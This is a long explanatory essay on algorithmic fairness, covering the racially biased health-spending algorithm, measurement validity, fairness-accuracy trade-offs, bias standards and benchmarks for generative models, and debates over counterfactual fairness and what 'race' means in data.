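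The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a commercial algorithm, but this team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health records, from one large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor was prompted to consider enrolling them.

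The algorithm did well when judged against its own label, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, average spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Clinical measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

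Hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers, including transport, job and childcare demands, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Since less spending did not mean less illness, an algorithm that predicted spending accurately was bound to understate Black patients' need.

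The team estimated the size of the effect by simulating a programme without the health gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted second figure measures the disparity using how ill patients turned out to be. A developer making predictions in advance would not know this.

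A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could have achieved. The team trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost label and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions label. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting cost, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

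Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In a simulation that followed the scores and otherwise chose at random, the figure was 18.3%, and the difference between the two is well within the range of chance. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

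The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they developed a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The case supports the critics on labels, but it complicates the division of metrics into two classes. Obermeyer and colleagues used a form of calibration, which is a bias-preserving metric, to expose the problem, but they calculated it against illness instead of cost. Independence, which requires equal selection rates, would have been a worse guide. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so their selection rate was already higher than white patients'. Equalizing the rates would have taken places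 away from Black patients, who were the sicker group.

The replacement label, a count of chronic conditions, may also understate need, though probably by less than spending does. A condition enters the records only if someone diagnoses it, and people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

### Whether a label measures what it is meant to measure

Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of error, and Jacobs and Wallach applied their methods to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). A construct is an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as health need, teaching ability or the risk of reoffending. To measure it, someone has to choose observable stand-ins and assume how they relate to it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the construct and the stand-in, which developers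 overlook because they use the same name for both.

They propose two broad checks. Reliability means that similar inputs give similar measurements. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience failed to get this from a score based on pupils' test results, which rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Validity means that the measurement captures the right thing, and it comes in degrees. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, several of which bear directly on the health algorithm:

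- **Content validity** asks whether the measure covers the construct and nothing else. Spending reflects access to care as well as illness.
- **Discriminant validity** asks whether the measure varies with things it should not. Black Americans have worse health on average, so a selected group that was only 18% Black should have raised suspicion.
- **Predictive validity** asks whether the measure predicts related facts left out of the model. Patients with the same predicted cost turned out to have different health.

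Convergent validity, meaning agreement with other measures of the same construct, can be falsely reassuring. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* disputes how much these checks would have achieved. It argues that the health algorithm would have passed a conventional evaluation of validity, because spending is easy to measure and predict, and that the real fault was that spending was an ethically inadequate stand-in for need. This is plausible if the evaluation only looked at averages across all patients. It is less persuasive against Jacobs and Wallach, whose checks include the comparison with health that revealed the problem.

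Researchers have since applied the approach to other data and systems. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a method that could identify the least biased of the available health labels using a sample of 1,024 patients. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models used to evaluate other systems' output.

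These methods address mismeasurement, so they help less when the label is right but the difference it records is unjust. Jacobs and Wallach point out that because historical racism has left socioeconomic status correlated with race in the United States, a measure of status that showed no such correlation would be suspect. A valid measure has to record the inequality that exists. In the employer's case, better measurement would identify the 30 people whom hostile supervisors failed, but the employer would still have to decide what to do about people whose schools never taught them the skills.

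### Is accuracy a neutral standard?

People who oppose fairness constraints often argue that the constraints make predictions less accurate. They say that if a court adjusts its risk scores to equalise results between groups, it will release more people who are dangerous. Governments and companies use similar language. A 2023 call for research from DARPA, the US defence research agency, referred to "well-studied trade-offs between accuracy and fairness".

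Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, replies that accuracy is always measured against a chosen variable. For a risk score like COMPAS, that variable is rearrest, and Cofone cites estimates that police are, on average, more than twice as likely to arrest Black suspects as white suspects. Correcting for that difference looks like a loss of accuracy when the score is measured against rearrest, but it may make the score more accurate at predicting reoffending.

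In the employer example, this reply works if hostile supervisors produced the labels and 60 people in each group could do the job. A model that copies the labels would be 100% accurate against them but 85% accurate about who could do the job, because it would wrongly reject 30 of the 200 people. A model that selected exactly the capable people would be only 85% accurate against the labels, so anyone who scored it that way would conclude that fairness had reduced accuracy by 15 points.

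However, the gain depends on knowing whom the supervisors misjudged, and equalizing selection rates does not provide that information. If the employer met a 60% target by choosing 30 more people from group 2 at random, about 13 of them would be able to do the job. The other 17 would not, and 17 capable people would still be rejected. Measured against people's actual ability, the decisions would be about 83% accurate, slightly worse than if the employer had copied the labels.

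If unequal schools produced the difference, the labels are correct and the trade-off is real. Selecting 60 people from each group would then mean hiring 30 people who lack the skills. There may be good reasons to accept that trade-off, perhaps while training those who need it.

Cofone's paper makes two further arguments, which are not equally strong. The first is that many definitions of fairness already include accuracy because they require equal error rates. But a developer can equalise error rates by making predictions worse for one group, so equal accuracy is not the same as high accuracy. The second, from Emily Black and colleagues, is that many different models usually achieve about the same accuracy on a given task but differ in how they treat groups. A developer who looks for a less discriminatory model can therefore often find one with little or no loss of accuracy. This shows that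 the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is often smaller than people claim, but not that it is a myth.

### When equal selection rates go wrong

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their case against bias-preserving metrics rests on the moral premise that at least some existing inequality is wrong. They grant that anyone who rejects this premise can also reject their argument. To support the premise, they collect evidence that success depends on much besides merit. For example, about 40% of children from the poorest income group in the United States remain in it as adults, compared with about 20% in the Nordic countries. Such figures suggest that institutions affect people's chances, but they do not show which of the resulting differences are unjust.

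Political philosophers disagree about which inequalities are unjust, as Hertweck and colleagues explain. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust if people are not responsible for them. John Rawls allowed some inequalities that arise from unequal talents, as long as social class does not determine them and the worst-off benefit. Some philosophers also think parents may give their children an advantage by reading to them at bedtime, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. A developer who wants to correct only unjust differences has to take a position on such cases.

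Equal selection rates could be the wrong response even if everyone agreed the difference was unjust. Wachter and colleagues concede that a lender who enforced equal rates without regard to income might drive more members of the disadvantaged group into bankruptcy. Liu and colleagues found this danger in their lending simulations.

Hertweck and colleagues describe a purer case, in which a severe congenital disorder is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines, and a test predicts the disorder perfectly. Doctors who follow the test will treat that group more often than the other, which violates independence, and the difference comes from an injustice. Yet nobody has a complaint about the doctors' decisions, because equalising the rates would mean withholding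 the treatment from someone who needs it or giving it, and the migraines it causes, to someone who doesn't.

Their second example is the opposite case. After a flood, rescue drones save more lives in the densely populated city, where most of one group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the other group lives. If operators send the drones to the city, people there are ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires moving towards equal chances of rescue, even if no injustice led the groups to settle where they did. They admit that this example is less secure than the first, because sending drones elsewhere saves fewer lives.

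The treatment example refutes the general rule that unjust differences call for independence, but it is less clear how far it applies to hiring. Only people with the disorder benefit from the treatment, whereas nearly every applicant wants the job, including those labelled unqualified. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many goods are more like the treatment than they seem, since a place on a course that is too demanding can harm a student. The same is plainly true of loans. It is much less true of a well-paid job with training, so the argument for equal selection rates is stronger there.

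### Bias that the model adds

Defenders of separation and sufficiency can answer critics that these metrics are meant to check whether a model has added bias of its own, perhaps because it learned from too few examples of one group, and not to judge whether society is just. Wachter and colleagues describe the metrics' purpose in much the same way. They recommend both kinds for testing, and they accept bias-preserving metrics for actual decisions where the existing differences are morally acceptable or the law aims only at formal equality.

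England's school exams in 2020 show why it is useful to distinguish errors that an algorithm adds from inequality that already exists. The pandemic had prevented pupils from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university entry, so the regulator used an algorithm that adjusted grades to fit each school's past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities removed this error by going back to teachers' predictions, but the existing inequality between the schools remained.

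Even for this narrower purpose, error rates are hard to calculate, because a bank doesn't know which of the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues note that the bank would often have to approve some applicants at random to find out. Selection rates don't require this information, so anyone with a record of the decisions and the applicants' groups can check them.

The defence also means that an organisation whose model passes can claim only that the model's errors, measured against a particular label, fall equally on each group. By that kind of standard, the health algorithm added almost no inequality, since it predicted cost nearly as well for Black patients as for white patients. A hospital that reported this as evidence of fairness would have been telling its patients about cost, which was the wrong quantity.

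## Bias: departure from what?

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it tends to miss the true value in one direction, so bias in this sense needs a reference point. The American health algorithm was close to unbiased as a predictor of spending and badly biased as a measure of illness. People who call a chatbot or an image generator biased also have some reference point in mind, but they often leave it unstated. Three are common:

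- **The world as it is.** An output is biased if it misstates the facts, such as the share of women among chief executives.
- **Equal treatment of groups.** An output is biased if it shows one group more often than another, or if changing only the group named in a request changes the answer.
- **A more just society.** An output is biased if it departs from what people would see once unjust disadvantages had gone.

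A lender can at least compare its model's predictions with recorded repayments. Generative models, which write text or make pictures on request, often have no such record for comparison, so the choice of standard matters more.

### One hundred chief executives

Suppose that 30 of every 100 chief executives in a country are women, and that a user there asks an image generator for 100 pictures of chief executives. Suppose also that, without discrimination and unequal childcare, the figure would be 45. (That number is invented, and any real estimate would be disputed.)

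| Women in 100 pictures | World as it is (30) | Equal treatment (50) | More just society (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 too few | 40 too few | 35 too few |
| 30 | unbiased | 20 too few | 15 too few |
| 50 | 20 too many | unbiased | 5 too many |

The generator that shows 10 women fails all three standards, so critics don't need to choose one. This can happen even if the developer trained it on perfectly representative photographs. For example, a generator that always drew the most typical chief executive would show 100 men.

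A developer who aims for 30 assumes that the user wants a sample that reflects the present. That suits a journalist illustrating an article about who runs companies today. Choosing that number also requires a reference population, and the user probably hasn't said whether small firms count, or which year or country to use.

Aiming for 50 assumes that men and women have an equal claim to appear, whatever share of the jobs they hold. A careers office designing a poster for schools might want this, but it would mislead the journalist. The rule is also awkward to extend beyond sex, because an ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population would have to appear as often as the majority. Aiming for 45 avoids that problem, but the developer has to decide which causes of the gap are unjust.

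The generator could instead ask the user what the pictures are for. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, favour something like this for open-ended requests. They point out that Google translates the Turkish "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Asking helps users who have a definite purpose and lets them choose the values. However, it slows everyone down, and a program that requests thousands of pictures may be unable to reply. The developer also has to decide whether to ask about ethnicity, age and disability as well as sex, and what to show users who ignore the question.

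### When identical treatment is a mistake

Wang and colleagues sort tests of language models by the kind of answer they call for. Descriptive tests have factual answers, while the answers to normative tests depend on stated values. Correlation tests, such as counting the jobs a model gives to men and women in made-up sentences, do not specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. The request for 100 chief executives is a correlation test.

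One review covered 37 fairness benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Some had more than one part, making 40 parts in all. For 23 of the 40 parts, nobody had specified whether a model's output should match the actual world or a better one. A model that treated every group identically would do well on 32 of the 40.

Identical treatment is sometimes wrong, though. The American military draft has applied to men and not to women. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness, and they built eight benchmarks to measure it. Each has 2,000 questions, half of which are correctly answered by distinguishing between two groups and half by treating them alike.

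Four of the benchmarks are descriptive and cover religion by country, the make-up of occupations, American law and grounds for asylum. For the legal questions, an author with legal training used case law to collect 66 situations in which different treatment is permissible, and the team then varied the wording. The four normative benchmarks cover harmful assumptions, offensive phrases, affirmative action in employment and cultural appropriation.

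The team used two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes the groups, out of the N that call for a distinction. Let W be the number of questions on which it distinguishes them when it should not.

Difference awareness = A / N

Contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

If a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 75%. A model that never distinguishes between groups has a difference awareness of zero. One that always distinguishes, and always picks the right group when there is one, scores 100% on difference awareness and 50% on contextual awareness.

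In late 2024 the team tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o were the least biased on older tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The team then gave three of the larger models instructions that earlier researchers had devised to reduce bias, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and some correct factual answers became wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the instructions made the models more likely to grant one group's claim than to reject both.

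Newer models behave similarly. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the normative benchmarks on ten models and asked each question again with a follow-up prompt. Averaged over the three follow-up prompts, difference awareness fell in 33 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action, it fell from 77% to 25%. For GLM-5.1, it rose on two of the four benchmarks. One of the three prompts only repeated the question, so the averages don't isolate the effect of asking a model to be unbiased.

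Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. Their remedy has the model decide whether group membership matters before it answers. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on affirmative action to 90%, but the model had mostly learned to favour a group more often. The published accuracy figures imply that its success on the questions calling for equal treatment fell from about 44% to 14%.

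The descriptive benchmarks are strong evidence against identical treatment as a general rule, because a wrong answer about the law is wrong whatever one's politics. The normative benchmarks are weaker evidence. In the affirmative action questions, the answer marked correct is to help an underrepresented minority into a well-paid occupation. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer "neither group" every time and score zero without overlooking any fact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They state the value behind each normative benchmark, let users choose among the benchmarks and generally advise against averaging them. The matching questions, where neither group needs help, use only lower-paid occupations, so a model could also score well by using wages and ignoring representation.

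### The Gemini images

In 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures when users asked for Nazi soldiers, and Google apologised. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, attribute this to enforcing diversity regardless of what the user intended. A generator that draws only male chief executives makes the opposite error. Gemini's error is easier to judge than the choice between 30 and 50 women, because the request concerned a historical group, and a view about what a just society would look like has no bearing on who served in it.

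Wang and colleagues nevertheless trace the Gemini images to the same fault as their other examples, a failure to tell fair differentiation from prejudice. In their own trial, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. This is weaker evidence of that fault than it seems, because they had told Gemini not to rely on stereotypes.

### What the tests measure

One of the best-known tests is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reading comprehension.

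Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found evidence for the second explanation. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If BBQ measures bias, its ranking should resemble those of other bias tests. Its ranking by accuracy was instead closer to those of reasoning tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. BBQ also yields a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often.

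The format of a test mattered more to a model's rank than the group it concerned. A model's rank on one benchmark's questions about gender predicted its rank on the same benchmark's questions about race better than its rank on another benchmark's questions about gender. Desai and colleagues caution that bias may be several different things, in which case valid tests of it could disagree. But then a developer can't use any one of them to certify that a model is unbiased in general.

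Another benchmark in the study, DecodingTrust-Fair, shows how a hidden standard can affect a score. The model uses a person's age, education, race, sex and other details to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on independence, which here means equal rates of high-income predictions across groups, so the test can penalise a model for predictions that accurately reflect real income inequality. Desai and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between scores on this test and general knowledge.

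Scores also depend on details that have nothing to do with fairness. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from BBQ and from the difference-awareness benchmarks. It used 22 formats, which differed in how the answer choices were laid out and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons, and ran each five times. In the median case, these differences in format explained 55% to 61% of the variance in BBQ bias scores and 90% in difference awareness.

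Those percentages compare the effect of layout with chance variation between runs of the same model, so they don't show that layout matters more than the choice of model. The rankings are more worrying, because in the examples Tang and colleagues display, models routinely moved between the top and the bottom of the table when only the layout changed. This weakens any precise comparison of models by difference awareness, but it does less to weaken the finding that scores fell when the same models received debiasing instructions.

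Tang and colleagues propose watching how models behave in conversation instead. They recorded whether a model gave way more readily to a partner it believed to be, for example, Black or female. This is closer to actual use, but the standard is still equal treatment except where identity is relevant, and someone has to identify those cases.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) argue in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* that three popular measures of stereotyping in open-ended text also rest on an unstated assumption of equal treatment. One compares the words a model uses to describe different groups, another compares how positive its sentences are, and the third scores the emotions its words convey. None specifies how large a difference must be before it is unjustified. Truong and colleagues want researchers to first state the harm or benefit at issue, the traits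 that should make no difference to it and the factors that can justify a difference. Readers could then see which standard the researchers had chosen, though this would not settle which one to use.

### What developers test, and against which standard

Developers still rely heavily on BBQ. In Desai and colleagues' list of the benchmarks that companies reported for recent model releases, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. BBQ tests whether a model's answers fit the evidence in a passage, which is a version of judging the model against the world as it is. A model can meet that standard perfectly and still draw 100 male chief executives, because BBQ includes no open-ended requests.

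DiscrimEval, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2023, measures bias as departure from equal treatment. The model decides whether to approve people for things like loans and jobs, and the researchers check whether the chance of a "yes" changes with age, sex or race. This standard is sensible for loan decisions, but Wang and colleagues point out that the questions also cover whom to date, where few people think age and sex should be irrelevant.

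Companies also test for political even-handedness, which some governments now demand. In 2025 Anthropic described a method that gives a model paired requests from opposing political sides and compares the quality of the two answers. The method applies equal treatment to viewpoints instead of social groups. This standard suits disputes about values, but when one side has much better evidence, two equally persuasive answers would misrepresent the facts.

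### Ranking models by one score

The available fairness scores conflict, so a company that might prefer a single score to this collection of tests could choose a different model depending on which score it used. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *HALF* (2025) reports that weighting results by the severity of the possible harm substantially changed the ranking of eight models. Even studies that use BBQ can be hard to compare, because researchers calculate its bias scores inconsistently, as *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

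Noise could explain some of the disagreement between audits, particularly if the best models are now so similar that small errors change their ranking. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) tested this by adding six weaker models to a panel of leading ones. Agreement between the audits remained very low, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The better-supported explanation, though unproven, is that the audits measure different things.

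*Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) argues that better measurement would not make a single ranking meaningful. For example, some blind users want automatic photo captions to mention a person's apparent gender, because it tells them about the social setting, while some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing gender at all. Improving a model on one count makes it worse on the other, and an average score hides the conflict. The paper recommends reporting separate results, so that buyers can pick those relevant to their intended use.

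### Mirror the world or correct it?

The argument for mirroring is strong for factual questions. If a user asks what share of chief executives are women, the answer is 30%, and reformers have as much reason as anyone to want that reported accurately. The disagreement is about requests that don't ask for a fact, such as "draw a chief executive".

Supporters of mirroring can argue that honesty matters here too, because someone who sees equal numbers of men and women in every generated boardroom may conclude that women are no longer underrepresented. They can add that mirroring is predictable, since anyone can check the output against labour statistics and no such figures exist for a just society. It also keeps a company from quietly imposing its own politics on millions of users.

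The honesty argument is weaker for pictures than for statements. Few people would call a careers poster with equal numbers of men and women a lie, because it makes no claim about current employment. Predictability requires the developer to choose a reference population and adjust the generator until its output matches. Without that adjustment, the generator would reproduce the proportions in the photographs it learned from, which may show a smaller share of women than the workforce has. Mirroring the workforce is also a political choice about what people see, but a more modest one, since people who disagree about justice can still agree on the employment figures.

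The case for correction is that pictures can help preserve the inequality they depict. If children mostly see men in charge, they may come to expect it. Researchers call the damage to a group's standing representational harm. A developer who knows that discrimination produced part of the gap would help sustain the gap by reproducing it. This argument depends on how much generated pictures influence expectations, which none of the bias tests described above measures. It also doesn't justify correcting every picture. Altering an image of a historical army doesn't improve anyone's career prospects, and it misleads the user about the past.

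Much of the objection to correction is an objection to doing it secretly. A developer could publish the default, say that it shows men and women equally often, and let users ask for current proportions instead. The journalist and the careers office would then both get what they need. Some users will never read the notice or change the setting, so they will get whatever default the developer chose. For these users, an equal split is easier to defend for a single illustrative picture, which can't show a proportion anyway, while the current 30 percent is easier to defend for a large set that a reader might take as a sample.

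## Race and gender as personal attributes or as social positions

Independence, separation and sufficiency all need a column in the data that records each person's race or sex. The formulas call it A, and each person has one value, just as they have one age. A developer could replace race with blood type and the calculations would run the same way. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that "black" and "white" are positions in a hierarchy, and object that the data record them as facts about individuals, with neither above the other.

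The objection matters most for definitions of fairness that depend on how a system would have treated a person of a different race, because working that out requires some idea of what race is.

### The same person with a different race

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. They accept that race affects other things about a person, so those things also change in the imagined world, and only what race does not influence stays fixed.

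One of their examples is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. The causal diagram has three arrows:

- race → red car
- aggressiveness → red car
- aggressiveness → accidents

An insurer cannot directly observe a driver's temperament, but it can observe the car. If it charges more for red cars, a group whose members drive red cars more often will pay more, even though they are no more dangerous.

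To take an invented example, suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. A woman in the group scores 3, so her aggressiveness must be 2. When the insurer changes her group in the model and recalculates, her score falls to 2. If the price depends on the score, it is unfair to her under the test, because she would have paid less as a member of another group. If the insurer subtracts the effect of race and charges for aggressiveness alone, she pays the same whichever group she belongs to. The insurer needs to know her race to do this, so it would fail the test if it deleted race from the data.

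In the general formula, X stands for a person's other recorded features and U for background causes that race does not influence. Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the prediction after someone sets the attribute to a′ in the model:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides start from the same person, with features x and actual group a.

Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from an entrance test and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex influence all three. One of their models subtracts the part of each student's test score and earlier grades that race and sex predict, then uses the remainder. Its typical error was 0.918, about 5% higher than the 0.873 of a model that used race, sex, test scores and earlier grades.

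That subtraction treats the whole gap between group averages as an effect of race or sex, an assumption the data cannot confirm. Kusner and colleagues admit that infinitely many causal models fit the same data. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes making people's assumptions explicit as an advantage of the method.

### What "changing only sex" would mean

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that one of those assumptions is wrong however a researcher draws the arrows. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished when departments were examined individually. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this kind of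 causal model, draws one arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. For Pearl, the direct arrow represents intentional discrimination. A researcher measures it by imagining that an applicant's sex changes while their choice of department stays the same.

The objection has four steps:

1. A causal model treats each arrow as a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle change without disturbing the others. Researchers call this modularity.
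2. A model with separate boxes for sex and department therefore assumes that sex would still be the same thing in a society where men and women chose departments alike.
3. But being a woman, as a social position, partly consists in patterns like these, including which subjects people expect women to study. The patterns help to make the position what it is, so they are not merely its effects.
4. Anyone who changes sex and holds those patterns fixed has therefore changed what "sex" means. "Changing only sex" describes nothing definite.

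The argument depends mostly on its third step. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes first. Being in August, by contrast, is part of what makes it summer in the northern hemisphere, not an earlier event that causes it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism as a social example. An individual Catholic may reject the Pope, but if the whole religion dropped him, "Catholic" would mean something else.

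To show that sex resembles Catholicism, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination. It would become the same kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the social pattern gives discrimination its moral character, so a test that excludes the pattern leaves out what it is meant to examine.

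The earlobe example explains well why laws protect some traits and not others, but it is less convincing as proof that nobody can vary a protected trait. The law may protect a category because of its social meaning even if membership depends on something narrower, such as descent. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also grant that one can change a single person's features without changing the category. A court can therefore leave the social meaning of sex as it is when it asks whether a woman would have been admitted if she were a man.

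Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that even for a single person, it can be unclear what would have happened if her race had been different. Suppose a lender that approves anyone who earns $60,000 refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000. The lender would still refuse her if she were not Latina but earned the same, but would approve her if she had also grown up in a richer district and earned $60,000. Philosophers often judge such counterfactuals by imagining the world most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina, but "similar" is too vague to determine which of these two worlds that is. Kasirzadeh and Smart give developers ten questions to answer before using counterfactuals, including what they take race to be and whom they consulted about it.

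Counterfactual fairness lets Nora's income change with her race if race influences income. They misdescribe the method when they also argue that it needs a biological view of race because it changes race and holds everything else about the person fixed. They argue more convincingly that a developer may not know which of Nora's features race influences.

### Changing the name on a job application

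In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. If "changing only race" describes nothing definite, it is hard to say what this experiment found. American law relies on the same idea. In 2020 the Supreme Court explained its test for sex discrimination as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

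Defenders of causal methods have mostly replied that the experiment changed something narrower than race. Kusner and colleagues suggest that it changed the employer's perception of race. Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that it changed a signal of race, and that sociological and moral considerations help decide what counts as such a signal. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements, some of which a researcher can change separately.

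In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) want to keep the plainer claim that race itself caused the worse treatment. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is red, and nobody can turn the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. On their account, race likewise summarises lower-level features, which may include names, appearance and schooling, and changing someone's race means changing some of these. Race can therefore be a cause even though it overlaps with its components. But the researcher has to state which features make up race, and Mossé and colleagues agree that choosing them is partly a moral judgement.

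*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) shows that this choice can change a finding. In one example, a prosecutor reads a file about an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. In later work, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann pointed out that a Black suspect there is "expected" and a white one "unexpected", so changing the suspect's race also changes how the rest of the file reads. Leavitt answers that an unexpected white suspect is still white. Researchers can compare two suspects from Brownsville, or a Black suspect from Brownsville with a white suspect from the wealthy Upper East Side, and both comparisons measure a causal effect of race on the prosecutor. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning using both kinds of comparison. Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when other traits were equal, but they did show one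 when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

Suppose hiring software ignores names but marks down graduates of Howard University, a historically Black university. Swapping the names changes nothing, so the software passes the test that exposed the employers. Swapping a typical Black applicant's whole profile for a typical white applicant's would reveal the problem. But it would also capture differences that an employer may legitimately consider, such as relevant experience, so a gap in scores would not prove discrimination on its own. Someone has to decide which features count as proxies for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that this decision is normative and political, and that developers now make it where judges once did.

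"Changing only race" can therefore mean several definite things, and the fourth step of the objection is too strong. Researchers still need to explain what they take race to be. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have since argued roughly this in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, where they accept that empirical tests of discrimination are possible if researchers defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

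### Which race goes in the column

A developer who has such a theory still has to fill in the race column. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that "race" covers several variables. These include the race a person identifies with, the race they report on forms, the race others take them to be, the race they believe others see, and physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and they suit different purposes. A study of bias among employers needs race as employers perceive it, while a study of disease rates may do better with the race people report on forms.

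It is unclear how Broward County classified defendants by race in the COMPAS data. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know. Other police records rely on self-identification, state records or an official's impression.

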